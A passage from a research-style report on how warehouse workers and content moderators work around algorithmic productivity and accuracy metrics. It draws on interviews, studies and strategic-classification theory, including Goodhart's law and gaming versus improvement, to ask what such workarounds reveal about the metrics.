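| A neighbour's scan | A colleague at the next station stows one item for a worker who is away | The software credits the scan to whoever is logged in |
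| False location | A worker clocks in by phone, using an app that fakes its GPS position | The clock-in app relies on the position that the phone reports |

### What the tricks suggest

Logging out and virtual picking may point to badly planned routes. The picker who reprinted barcodes said people who followed the computer had to keep making the same trips back and forth. If she was right, the software was wasting Amazon's time as well as hers. But pickers don't see all the reasons for a route. Amazon says it works backwards from each delivery promise and queues orders by priority, so a route that looks senseless on the floor may be needed to get an urgent parcel onto a lorry.

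Neither trick necessarily fixes a bad route. When a picker logs out, a colleague gets the same long walk, and the order is delayed by five minutes. With virtual picking, somebody still has to fetch the goods, and Cheon and Erickson don't explain when this happens. The picker improves on the software's plan if she later collects everything in one sensible round. If she only postpones the walking, her recorded rate rises although she picks no faster, and the inventory record is wrong until the goods are fetched.

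The two tricks also leave different evidence. If several pickers in succession log out of the same route, Amazon could find the pattern in its login records and send someone to walk the route. A picker who scans reprinted barcodes makes a bad route look quick, which hides the fault from anyone who relies on the data.

"Pick and choose" is better evidence that the metric does not measure effort. The picker handles every item, light or heavy, and passes nothing on to a colleague. She changes only the order, getting ahead on the chocolate bars to make up for the time she will lose on the popcorn machines. She would have little reason to do this if the rate gave extra credit for bulky goods. One interviewee said Amazon should reward people for large items that are hard to process.

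Batch scanning also exploits a metric that records only part of the job, but Amazon has a better case for its procedure here. Scanning each book as it goes onto the shelf guards against miscounting, and the stower who described batch scanning admitted that it worked only if he had counted correctly. According to Wolters Kluwer's account of the French decision, Amazon argued that very short intervals between scans tend to mean a safety risk or an inventory error. Batch scanning may therefore sometimes have set off Amazon's own warning, at least in France. How much working time it saves depends on how long the shelving takes.

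The menu screen, the held-back scan and the neighbour's scan suggest that workers have too little rest, or too little freedom to decide when to take it. Workers who could go to the toilet freely would probably not need a colleague to cover for them. Some also sit on boxes or cases of water because there are no chairs at their stations and the break room is far away. Workers could also use the same tricks to hide idling. Amazon told the French authority that it measured short gaps around breaks and the start and end of shifts because supervisors could not personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations.

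Some workers have asked for rest openly. Labor Notes' *‘Delay, Deny, Discipline’ Is Amazon’s Real Pregnancy Policy, Workers Say* (2026) reports a lawsuit concerning Willamina Barclay, a pregnant picker in Rochester, New York, who had asked managers many times for a seat and extra breaks. According to the suit, when she felt lightheaded and pleaded for a seat, a manager refused because he would "have to give everybody else a chair". If the allegation is true, the manager already knew that other people wanted to sit down, so he would have learned nothing new from seeing a worker sitting on a case of water.

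Faking a phone's location to clock in is evasion, because it lets a worker arrive late or leave early on full pay, and colleagues may have to cover. It exposes a flaw in the clock-in app but is very weak evidence of whether the targets or breaks are reasonable. The interviewee who described it also complained of losing an hour for clocking out a minute late. Harsh penalties may therefore add to the temptation, though people fake their hours where penalties are mild too.

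### Playing the game or refusing it

Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks through Burawoy's idea of a work game, in which workers who try to win also come to accept the rules. They distinguish three forms of resistance:

- **Active consent-resistance:** workers accept the aim of a high rate or a clean time-off-task record, but deceive the software to achieve it. Most of the tricks belong here, including virtual picking, "pick and choose" and using the few minutes before time off task begins to go to the toilet.
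- **Passive consent-resistance:** workers break a rule without managers noticing, but keep working towards their rate. Sitting on a sturdy box is an example.
- **Non-consenting resistance:** workers avoid working under the system at all, for instance by faking their location or hiding in the toilets.

This explains why people who resent the rate can also take pride in beating it. The stower who scanned books in batches described his method proudly. But the classification depends on the worker's attitude to the rules, so it puts actions that may have the same cause into different categories. A quick trip to the toilet counts as active and a minute sitting on a box as passive, although workers may do both because they get too little rest.

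The two researchers also argue, less convincingly, that Amazon is unlikely to act against most tricks because they serve management's interest in high productivity. Burawoy's machinists earned their bonuses by producing more parts. Scanning reprinted barcodes raises a picker's recorded rate, but Amazon gains only if more goods leave the warehouse.

Cheon and Erickson found little evidence of collective action. Workers shared tricks online but rarely exchanged advice in person, because they worked fast at separate stations. The researchers suggest that measuring workers individually encourages individual games, and that Amazon's opposition to unions may also contribute. Recruiting through online forums may have made organised workers harder to find, although Cheon also read union newsletters and attended a union event.

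Lewis Silkin's *Amazon fined for excessive and illegal employee monitoring* reports that staff at Amazon's Coventry warehouse went on strike in January 2023, the first strike by the company's British workers, and cited unattainable targets and surveillance among their reasons. The month before, an Amazon executive had told Parliament that the company could dismiss workers for missing targets. When workers strike, they state their complaint to management directly, so nobody has to infer it from odd patterns in the scans.

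### Warehouses outside Amazon

Amazon was neither the first nor the only company to measure workers this way. Nataraj (2025), in *Technology and the labour process*, describes Indian e-commerce warehouses where software sets how many parcels workers must process in a given time. It is harder to tell whether workers elsewhere find similar faults and respond in similar ways.

Adam Barr worked for several months in 2016 as a picker at a branch of Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, walking the aisles to fill eight online orders at a time. In *Microresistance*, Barr (2018) recalls that the pickers' target generally left no time to reach the starting point, handle heavy goods or help customers. Pickers regularly missed it. The store rarely if ever fired anyone for this alone, but managers brought it up in disciplinary proceedings. The complaint closely resembles the one about popcorn machines,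 although the two targets came from different employers.

The Sainsbury's pickers sometimes had the opposite aim from Amazon's. William Golding, who worked in another large branch, told Barr that he periodically left his handset logged in over lunch. This sharply lowered his average rate, and the software set a lower target for the store the following week. He received a disciplinary warning for human error but preferred that to missing his targets every week. Like the piece-rate machinists of the 1940s, he managed his recorded output to influence future targets, though he was trying to lower them rather than keep them from rising. Amazon's French warehouses gave workers a weaker reason to hold back. According to Wolters Kluwer, a worker whose weekly performance fell by more than 10 percent from the week before could receive a letter about possible retraining, so an unusually fast week put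 them at risk of a letter the next.

Scans of reprinted barcodes make Amazon's pickers look faster in the records than they are, while Golding's lunch breaks made him look slower. Workers distort a metric differently depending on how the employer uses it, so an analyst needs to know how it is used before correcting for the distortion.

Craig Gent, a British writer, has studied distribution work since his 2018 doctoral thesis. Like Cheon and Erickson, he found that constant attention to devices leaves workers little chance to talk. But according to their summary, he found managers largely absent from the shop floor, whereas their interviewees described managers checking badges and judging excuses. Unlike them, he also found a small group of workers who had developed enough shared understanding, or "collective guile", to coordinate slowdowns, so isolation evidently makes collective resistance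 difficult but not impossible.

Gent's later book, *Cyberboss*, draws on interviews with a handful of British warehouse, supermarket and delivery workers. Protean's *The Workplace Arms Race* (2025), a review of the book, describes how they tampered with scanners to take unauthorised breaks, shared codes stolen from supervisors, slowed down to lower the targets, and reported items missing to avoid handling them. A supermarket picker called Todd marked every DVD order as out of stock so that he could send customers the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One* instead.

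If the false reports of missing items clustered on heavy goods, they might reveal the same fault as "pick and choose". Either way, a customer may go without the item, and the stock count is wrong. Todd's substitutions mainly reflect his taste in films. Gent (2024), in *The Everyday Resistance of Slacking Off at Work*, accepts that such acts have various motives and often no explicit ideology, but warns that ignoring them gives a false impression of how well managers control behaviour. Protean criticises Gent for drawing sweeping conclusions about the global industry from a few British workplaces.

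The best counterexample is an American grocery warehouse where Christopher Elliott took a job in 2006, which he describes in a post for LSE Business Review. A computer gave each worker spoken instructions through a headset, one case at a time. It also set a standard time for each trip, using a formula that included the distance and the number, size and weight of the cases. So software could allow for long walks and heavy goods well before Cheon's interviewees complained that theirs did not.

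Workers at this warehouse had to reach 95 percent of the standard to avoid discipline. Each percentage point above 100 added one percent to their pay, up to 130. Many treated the score as a contest. They looked down on colleagues who managed only the minimum, and some aimed for 200 percent, although it earned no more than 130. Elliott contrasts this with workplaces where colleagues usually scorn people who exceed the expected rate.

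The fairer formula may have helped, but so may the bonus, the easier duties that management gave to the fastest workers, and the rivalry among a mostly male workforce. We can't tell from a single case which of these mattered. Tight computer control did not by itself produce the kind of resistance that Cheon and Erickson describe. The workers' enthusiasm did not mean that the system was good for them, either. Each of them lifted about 30,000 pounds of freight in a typical shift, and a worker racing to reach 200 percent probably would not have reported that this was too much.

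## How content moderators respond to speed and accuracy targets

Content moderators decide which posts, videos and live streams stay on a social media platform. Their targets can be as tight as a warehouse picker's, but their work is judging other people's posts. When a moderator takes a shortcut, much of the harm falls on users who don't know about it.

### From flag to score

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, outlines a process in which automated systems check each new upload against a database. Platforms also run classifiers, which are models trained to recognise forbidden content, and users report material. According to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), both the software's flags and users' reports feed the queue for human reviewers.

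A moderator opens an item, compares it with the platform's rules and chooses an action, usually within seconds. The moderator may be able to leave the post up, remove it, or down-rank it, which makes it less visible. A quality check then compares the decision with someone else's, and the result counts toward an accuracy score.

Platforms have good reasons to want both speed and accuracy. A threat or a video of an assault does harm while it waits in the queue, and two users who post the same thing should get the same treatment.

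### What the targets demand

Most published figures for these targets come from workers and people who study them. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India. Gebrekidan (2026), in *Unveiling*, spoke to 11 current and former TikTok workers in London, with support from a British tech workers' union. The labour-rights group Equidem conducted 113 interviews with moderators and data labellers, who tag examples for training AI; Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* summarises its findings. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study for GIZ, the German government's development agency, draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations.

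| Workplace | Volume | Time per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators in India (Chatterjee and colleagues) | About 1,500 items per eight-hour shift | 15 to 20 seconds | At least 95 percent |
| TikTok, London (Gebrekidan) | At first 1,000 videos a day, later 172 an hour | About 21 seconds at the later rate | Above 90 percent |
| Colombia and Kenya (Equidem, in Altiorem) | 700 to 1,000 cases per shift | 7 to 12 seconds | Measured, but no figure given |
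| Data work and moderation, various countries (GIZ) | No figure given | 50 seconds, according to one expert | Not one mistake allowed, according to another participant |

The Indian figures are consistent with each other, since 1,500 items in eight hours leaves 19 seconds for each, before any breaks. Equidem's are less consistent, since even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and twenty minutes. The time per case may be a limit rather than an average, or the numbers may come from different workplaces. Equidem's figures are better evidence that workers feel rushed than of exactly how fast they work.

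The speed and accuracy targets conflict because hard cases take longer. An Indian moderator who spends two minutes on one post uses the time allotted for about six. In London, moderators had to watch every video to the end, mostly at double speed. At 172 videos an hour, a moderator watching at double speed could get through about 42 seconds of footage per video, with no time left to decide. Moderators were also allowed a minute to check the guidelines, but anyone who regularly used it would have missed the hourly target.

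Pay and jobs depend on the scores. Equidem found that bonuses could make up as much as 70 percent of pay and that employers withheld them as discipline. At TikTok, a moderator whom Gebrekidan calls Julius said that scoring below 90 percent three or more times in a row could lead to a "performance improvement plan", which he described as a way of letting people go.

### What "accuracy" measures

An accuracy score sounds like the share of a moderator's decisions that are right. In practice it is the share with which a checker agrees, and that can be quite different. Suppose a moderator and a checker each make the right choice between keeping and removing a post 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

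0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

A moderator who is right 95 percent of the time would score about 90.5 percent, which misses the Indian target and barely meets TikTok's. A good checker should do better than this. TikTok's moderators could dispute a score, but Julius said the back-and-forth was stressful and wasted everyone's time.

Reviewers disagree in practice. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that the majority verdict of three human reviewers differed measurably from a single review. For *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), Blackwell held workshops with 33 moderation professionals. One said that about a third of annotators disagreed about material rated "toxic" in one of the biggest datasets. Julius also said that doing 0.2 percent better than a colleague could decide who got a bonus. If that referred to accuracy, a gap that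 small might depend on which analyst checked whose work.

A high accuracy score can also hide poor work on the cases that most need a human. If nine items in ten are easy, a moderator who gets all of those right and decides the rest by coin toss will still score about 95 percent. On a shift of 1,500 items, that means about 75 wrong decisions, all on hard cases.

Measuring moderators' agreement with a checker is still defensible. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on automated content labelling, notes that platforms largely don't allow frontline reviewers to use discretion. If the checker knows the policy well, a moderator who disagrees has usually misread it. But when the checker's habits depart from the policy, the moderator scores better by guessing what the checker will say. Moderators probably do this sometimes, but there is little direct evidence of how often.

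### Two steps or four

The clearest example of a target changing decisions comes from the Indian study. Chatterjee interviewed moderators and observed their work through screen-sharing. One, a 28-year-old who moderated audio for an Indian social media platform, said she would never recommend down-ranking because it took time. Down-ranking took four steps on her screen, compared with two for removing a post or ending a live stream.

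*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025) describes a moderator who skipped the items flagged for down-ranking, so content such as impersonations often stayed on the platform until another moderator intervened.

The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), a press release about the same research, reports instead that moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove problematic content than to down-rank it, because removal took two steps instead of four. Both accounts can be true, since a moderator who can skip an item may leave it up, while one who has to deal with it will be tempted to take it down. An expert interviewed for the GIZ study described moderators who could not skip any of their "tickets".

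An impersonation that the moderator skips can go on deceiving people. When she removes a post that the rules would only have made less visible, the harm falls on its author, who loses more than the platform intended.

The platform presumably offers down-ranking because removal is sometimes too harsh. The two extra steps discourage moderators from using it, which is a fault by the platform's own standard. This fault is unusually easy to check. The platform could count how often moderators down-rank the items flagged for it, then shorten the procedure and see whether their decisions change. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend standardising the number of steps, along with a separate queue for each type of violation and a rulebook that moderators can consult quickly.

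### Quick cases, highlighted words and short lists

The Indian moderators also saved time by first reviewing items they could assess quickly and leaving the more complex ones for later. If harmful posts are often the complex ones, this order keeps them up longest, even though the daily count of reviewed items looks good.

They also relied on the software's suggestions. A supervisor had told one moderator to leave no words highlighted in yellow on a profile, and Chatterjee watched the moderator delete them without considering the context. This approach would remove a joke that contains a listed word, and it could miss a threat in coded language, which might contain no highlighted words. One of Blackwell's participants said that such language can change faster than people can detect it.

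Over time, moderators reduced the guidelines to short lists of "dos and don'ts" covering violations that were easy to remember and ethically clear. This partly reflects expertise, and it may make decisions on obvious cases more reliable, but it helps little with unclear ones. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that moderation decisions are "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven", meaning that a moderator settles for a decision that seems reasonable, whether or not a colleague would make the same one.

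### Testimony and measured errors

People elsewhere in the industry describe similar behaviour. One of Blackwell's participants said moderators under productivity pressure "game the system" and cut corners, "which then leads to mistakes". Another said productivity and accuracy metrics lead to shortcuts that eventually cause flaws. Her participants ranged from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents, so some were describing other people's work.

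In *Behind the "For You"*, Lúcio (2026) draws on more than four years as a moderator for outsourcing firms and for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. He describes relentless metrics and constant competition between colleagues, and argues that the problems run across the industry. His account and Gebrekidan's are good evidence of what the targets feel like, but neither could count wrong decisions. Chatterjee and colleagues have stronger evidence because they observed shortcuts directly, but 16 interviews cannot show how common the shortcuts are or how many errors they cause.

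Other researchers have measured moderation errors without examining speed and accuracy targets. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reassessed posts from Bluesky, a social network that uses both human and automated moderation. The researchers judged 83.7 percent of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful to be unsafe, and the rest, about one in six, to be harmless. They also judged 34.6 percent of a set of unlabelled "near-moderated" posts to be unsafe, compared with 2.7 percent of randomly chosen posts. Bluesky's moderation therefore labels some harmless posts and misses some harmful ones, but these figures don't separate human mistakes from the software's or show whether moderators were rushed.

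Some errors would remain without any quotas. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) examined a sample of comments from Reddit, where volunteers do much of the moderating. In about 2 percent of cases, the outputs of two classifiers both differed from the moderators' decision. Most of these were highly offensive comments that moderators had approved. A platform could measure how many errors targets add by giving similar moderators different quotas for the same queue and asking experts to recheck a sample of their decisions.

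### Can the shortcuts corrupt the software?

Platforms use human decisions to train automated moderation, so a wrong decision can affect how later posts are moderated. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system trained on one million to five million human-annotated videos, depending on the type of content. The system cut human labour by 27 to 85 percent. Gebrekidan reports that TikTok's London workers also helped to correct and train its detection systems. If moderators habitually removed posts that should have been down-ranked, a model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same.

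Platforms also use people to check the software. *QUEST* (2021), a paper on simulating moderation queues, describes sending human reviewers a sample of the content that classifiers have caught, to measure the classifiers' accuracy. This only works if the reviewers judge the content independently. When a moderator deletes every highlighted word, she confirms the software's false alarms as well as its correct detections, which makes the software seem more accurate than it is.

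Facebook (2020) warned that ignoring mistakes in human labels could lead to wrong estimates of how much content breaks the rules. Its system, *CLARA*, combines several reviewers' decisions and estimates how certain the result is. Combining decisions works well when mistakes are random. If three reviewers each independently get 10 percent of items wrong, their majority verdict is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. Combining decisions works much less well when a target gives all three the same reason to choose the quicker option.

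The damage could again be greatest in hard cases. *Training with Low-Label-Quality Data*, which used data from Meta among other sources, explains that items near the boundary between allowed and forbidden are hard to label correctly but especially valuable for training. It found that getting several reviews of those items helped.

The evidence for the last step is thin. None of these studies traces a model's errors back to moderators' quotas, and companies can protect themselves by using better labels. The system described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, for example, must pass a test against labels from policy specialists before anyone relies on its figures. Rushed moderators are plausibly making automated moderation worse, but so far this is an inference from how the pipeline works.

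### Resistance or compliance?

Much of this conduct is not resistance in any ordinary sense. The moderator who deleted the highlighted words was following her supervisor's instructions. The audio moderator who avoided down-ranking departed from the procedure, but she did so to keep up her pace. She is closer to the Amazon workers who gamed the scanner but accepted the goal of a high rate, except that her shortcut affected strangers' posts.

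The GIZ study mentions workers "resisting and cheating" these systems, but its example is an online microworker who kept working through relatives' accounts after being removed from a platform. It gives no comparable case of a moderator. The TikTok workers who disputed their scores are a better example of resistance because they openly contested what the system had recorded about them.

In the Indian study, a freelance moderator's work group received a message telling people who couldn't meet the targets that they "may leave". A moderator under that threat may take a shortcut even if she thinks the content policy is sensible. Her shortcut is poor evidence of a fault in the policy, but decent evidence that the employer enforces its volume target more strictly than its instructions to consider context.

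The employer may also never see this evidence. When a moderator wrongly removes a post, the software records a completed item, and counts it as accurate if the checker agrees with her. A courier's app, by contrast, at least records a declined order as a refusal.

### Why the information rarely gets out

The users who are harmed can't easily fill this gap. One of Blackwell's participants complained that when TikTok removed users' posts, those users often could not find out which rule they had broken, even after an appeal. They cannot tell whether a moderator considered the decision carefully or made it in two clicks instead of four.

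Moderators know why they make mistakes, but many have signed strict secrecy agreements. The researcher Antonio Casilli, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, described their contracts as "really NDAs disguised as work contracts". Some secrecy is justified because moderators handle users' private material, and platforms also worry that rule-breakers will exploit details of how moderation works. But an agreement broad enough to cover targets and menus also stops moderators from explaining their mistakes.

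Outsourcing also makes it harder for moderators to report problems to platforms. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse* (2025) describes moderators as kept at arm's length from the companies they serve. A moderator who finds that a platform's menu encourages wrong decisions may have to tell a supervisor at a contractor, which then has to tell the platform. A contractor competing for the next contract has little reason to admit that its staff can't both meet the client's targets and follow the client's policy. Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues worked with members of the African Content Moderators Union to establish how this outsourced work is organised in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025).

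Insecure jobs make complaining even riskier. Chatterjee said that India's employment crisis made workers unlikely to complain, and that many were new graduates who hoped the job would lead to something better. Mark Graham, who directs the labour research group Fairwork, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that companies can very easily move these jobs elsewhere. Gebrekidan reports that TikTok had dismissed more than 400 employees in London by November 2025, after announcing cuts in its trust and safety department. Both she and Lúcio used pseudonyms to protect their sources.

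Teleperformance and PartnerHero, two outsourcing firms, told the Bureau that they were committed to employees' welfare, and a third, Telus, said it offered unlimited wellness breaks. One London TikTok worker said that wellness sessions there did not count towards his "utilization" score, so nobody could spare the time to attend. Scores like this may keep workers from taking the breaks they are offered, and a company that looks only at its wellness policy won't notice.

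Platform employees could still visit the contractors and ask questions. A participant in Blackwell's workshops, discussing Facebook, called working with the outsourcing sites essential but gruelling, and said that Facebook's performance reviews rewarded launching new features instead.

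## What a workaround can and cannot show about the algorithm's objective

A courier who declines a $3 order and a picker who scans reprinted barcodes are both responding to a number that software keeps about them. Their conduct is ambiguous evidence about that number, because a bad metric, low pay, a mistaken belief and dishonesty can all lead to the same behaviour. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to tell such cases apart, mostly with lending, insurance and university admissions in mind, but much of their reasoning also applies to work.

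### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), he observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing the reformulation.

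The slogan is too sweeping, because a flawed target can still push people in the right direction. Majka and El-Mhamdi split a metric into two parts, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is everything else that moves the metric. They then work out what happens to the goal among cases with higher and higher scores, and distinguish four outcomes:

- With no Goodhart effect, the metric stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
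- In the benign case, the metric stops tracking the goal among the top scorers, but the goal keeps rising anyway.
- In the weak case, the goal stops short of its maximum however high the metric goes.
- In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum as the metric rises.

The outcome depends on how the discrepancy *ξ* is distributed and how it relates to the goal *G*. Suppose that *G* and *ξ* are independent, that both follow bell curves centred on zero, and that *G* has twice the variance of *ξ*. On average, the goal then accounts for two thirds of a very high score. The strong case can arise when the discrepancy sometimes takes extreme values and tends to be large where the goal is small. Virtual picking, in which warehouse workers scan copied barcodes without visiting the shelves, would fit the strong case if the pickers who did it most also fetched the fewest goods.

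This model identifies high scorers but doesn't show how they got their scores. To interpret a workaround, an observer also needs to know what the worker changed and what effect the change had.

### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, draw the distinction in terms of cause and effect. Call the outcome that the decision-maker cares about *Y*, and the score *Ŷ*. A person who learns how the score works changes something about themselves to raise it. If the change also raises *Y*, it is an improvement. If it raises *Ŷ* and leaves *Y* where it was, it is gaming. For a scoring rule *f*, they define

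*I*(*f*) = (average *Y* after people respond to *f*) − (average *Y* before)

and say that the rule encourages improvement if *I*(*f*) is positive, and gaming otherwise.

The main example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants hear of this and contribute more. If contributing builds skill, they become better engineers, but if skilled people merely happen to contribute more, the applicants' skill stays the same. Applicants do exactly the same thing in both cases, so nobody can tell just by watching them whether they are becoming better engineers.

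A rule can also encourage improvement while rewarding something that has no effect on the outcome if the easiest way to raise the score involves doing something useful. Scanning a barcode doesn't put a book on a shelf, but a warehouse can safely reward scans as long as shelving more books is the easiest way to get more scans. Reprinted barcodes are a problem because scanning them is easier than shelving books. A workaround like this may therefore mean that a metric that used to work no longer does.

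Under this definition, a rule that makes most people a little better and a few much worse can still have a positive *I*(*f*). Somebody also has to choose *Y*. Miller and colleagues mostly take the decision-maker's point of view, though they acknowledge an argument by Burrell and others that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to control decisions about themselves. When the picker opens a menu screen to stop the clock before going to the toilet, it is gaming if *Y* is the number of items picked that day, but an improvement if *Y* includes her health.

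Whether people manipulate a score or improve also depends on the effort each takes. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can either manipulate their score with little effort or improve with more effort and a better chance of a large gain. In the model, a firm that anticipates manipulation sets a stricter threshold, and more people improve because manipulation no longer raises their scores enough.

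That is an argument for higher targets only if, as the model assumes, honest effort raises the score more than manipulation does. Virtual picking is probably easier than walking faster and raises the recorded rate more. Where that is so, a higher target just gives pickers another reason to copy barcodes.

### A worked example

Batch scanning, in which a worker scans a pile of identical books before shelving any of them, is a workaround that can be hard to classify. The following numbers are invented.

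A stower has ten identical books. Scanning and shelving them one at a time takes 80 seconds. Scanning them in a batch takes 20 seconds, and shelving the pile takes another 30. Suppose the software measures the time from the first scan of a group of items to the last, but not the gap before the next group. It then counts the shelving time when she works one book at a time, because the shelving happens between scans, but not when she scans a batch and shelves the pile afterward.

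Her recorded time per book falls from 8 seconds to 2, but her real time falls only to 5, so half of the recorded saving is real. She appears to work four times as fast as before, when she is working 1.6 times as fast.

Now suppose that a share *p* of batches is miscounted, that each miscount takes 300 seconds to fix, and that scanning books one at a time causes no miscounts. A batch of ten books then takes 50 + 300*p* seconds on average. Batching saves time only if this is less than 80 seconds, so *p* must be below 10 percent.

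| Batches with a miscount | Recorded time per book | Real time per book, including corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 5 percent | 2 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| 10 percent | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 20 percent | 2 seconds | 11 seconds |

Below 10 percent, the trick is an improvement by the employer's standard, but the metric exaggerates the gain, so the trick can reasonably be called both gaming and improvement. At exactly 10 percent, it is pure gaming. Above 10 percent, the warehouse loses time even though its records show a very fast stower.

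The trick shows that the timer leaves out part of the job, but not whether the company should keep the rule that every book needs its own scan. The rule adds 24 seconds for every ten books, which is a waste if 2 percent of batches contain a miscount but well worth it if 20 percent do. A manager would have to find the miscount rate elsewhere, perhaps by checking shelves against the inventory.

The stower is also poorly placed to judge this. Her recorded time is 2 seconds whatever the miscount rate, and somebody else probably loses the 300 seconds, such as a picker who finds items missing from the shelf, so she could sincerely but wrongly believe she has found a better method.

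### Learning from how people respond

In the invented example we know the true times, but a real employer has to find out what affects the outcome. *Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) argues that people's efforts to raise their scores can help reveal this.

In one thought experiment, a university notices that two things predict how well students will do: their school grades and the make of car their parents drive on the visit day. Only grades affect how well students do, but the two are correlated, so past records can't show which one matters. In the simplest version, the two features have equal values for each applicant. A rule that gives each feature a weight of one half then predicts perfectly, as does any other pair of weights that adds up to one.

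The model assumes a true linear relation,

*y* = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + noise

in which a feature matters only if its true weight *β* isn't zero. The process then runs as follows:

1. The university publishes its current estimate of the weights.
2. Each applicant has a limited budget of effort and spends all of it on the feature that raises the score most for its cost.
3. The university observes the changed features and, later, how each student actually does.
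4. After a batch of applicants, it recalculates the weights from all the data so far by least squares, a method that minimises the squared prediction errors.
5. It publishes the new weights, and the next applicants respond to those.

Suppose the university starts with a weight of one half on each of two features, grades and cars, and applicants rent expensive cars that raise the second feature by 2. The rule predicts that their results will rise by 1, but they don't rise at all. The next calculation therefore reduces the weight on cars, which makes renting one less worthwhile. If applicants had instead studied and raised their grades by 2, their results would have risen by 2 rather than the predicted 1, and the next calculation would have increased the weight on grades.

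The first main theorem is that the estimates become accurate for features that enough people have changed. If the university chooses the batch size well, the error bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people, so halving the bound takes about four times as many people.

A second theorem extends this to every feature, but only if the university actively explores. When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, it has to pick one that puts a large weight on something nobody has tried to change. Bechavod and colleagues show how it can otherwise get stuck, using an example with true weights of 1 and 2. The first published rule happens to favour the less important feature, so everyone invests in that one. The university estimates that feature's weight correctly but sets the other to zero and never corrects it. A warehouse that has only ever rewarded speed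 could likewise fail to learn the value of careful shelving, because nobody has had a reason to try it.

The theorems rest on the strong assumptions that people know the published rule, everyone has some budget to respond, and the decision-maker eventually sees each person's true outcome. The changes people make must also be real. Bechavod and colleagues exclude deceit, such as cheating in an exam, because it can't affect the outcome whether or not the feature matters. This rules out many of warehouse workers' workarounds. When a picker scans a copied barcode, the company may learn that its records of shelf visits are unreliable, but not whether real visits are necessary.

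### Changing the rule on purpose

A decision-maker can learn faster by deliberately varying the published rule and watching what people do, rather than waiting for retraining to change the incentives, as Bechavod and colleagues do. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) take this approach in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*. To estimate the true weights, the decision-maker first observes people with no rule in force, then rewards each feature in turn to see how behaviour shifts. It uses this information to calculate which rule would produce the most informative data, and runs an ordinary regression on the results. The method also allows for a single action that affects several features at once, as when rushing increases both scans and miscounts.

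Their method recovers the true weights only if the decision-maker can see every feature that affects the outcome. A different procedure can find the rule that leads to the best outcomes even when some features are hidden. The decision-maker records the average outcome with no rewards, then rewards one visible feature at a time and records the gain from each. It can also test the features at the same time, each on a separate group. A warehouse could reward speed in one group and accurate counts in another, then compare how many goods each group shelved correctly.

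The best rule for producing good outcomes may not be the best for predicting them. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, people who drive minivans tend to drive carefully, because many of them are worried parents. An insurer can use this to predict accidents, but someone who buys a minivan to get a lower premium won't become more careful.

An employer would face practical difficulties in running such experiments. Shavit and colleagues assume that new people arrive each round, but a warehouse would be testing its rules on workers who remember the previous round. The ratchet effect would give those workers a reason to hold back during the experiment. The method also needs outcomes that appear quickly. A miscount may come to light within weeks, but a back injury may take years to appear. Some workers would also spend the experiment under rules the employer expects to be worse.

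Hidden differences between workers are another problem. Experienced stowers may scan in batches more often and also miscount less, which would make the trick look safer than it is for beginners. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) shows how rule changes can help here too. If the decision-maker sets the rule without regard to who is subject to it, for instance at random, the rule is unrelated to experience. An analyst can estimate how much the rule changes behaviour, then use only that change to estimate how behaviour affects outcomes. Harris and colleagues tried this on partly synthetic admissions data in which, by design, scores on the SAT entrance exam had no effect on university grades. Ordinary regression wrongly found an effect, but their method did not.

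A warehouse could test whether batch scanning causes miscounts by allowing it on randomly chosen shifts, banning it on the rest, and comparing the miscounts. The comparison would be misleading if the ban also affected miscounts in some other way, such as by annoying stowers and making them careless.

This research is a good guide to what evidence to collect, but it has rarely been applied in real workplaces. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, surveys the field and concludes that it still needs a concrete domain in which to apply its theory. She also notes that people seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them.

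### Four rival explanations

An employer who discovers a workaround and can't run a clean experiment has at least four possible explanations to consider. The metric may be faulty. The metric may be fine, and workers may want higher pay or less demanding work than the employer offers. Workers may have a false belief about the algorithm. Or they may be acting opportunistically, meaning that they exploit a loophole at someone else's expense. Each explanation predicts different signs, though no single sign is conclusive.

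| Explanation | Outcome data | After a rule change | Spread across sites | Workers' own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty metric | Scores and real results come apart | It fades when the employer corrects the metric and leaves pay alone | It appears wherever employers use the metric | Many describe the same specific obstacle |
| Conflict over pay or effort | Workers gain money or rest, and the employer bears a cost | It fades when pay rises or the target falls, with the same metric | It is commonest where pay is low or targets are high | They talk about money or exhaustion |
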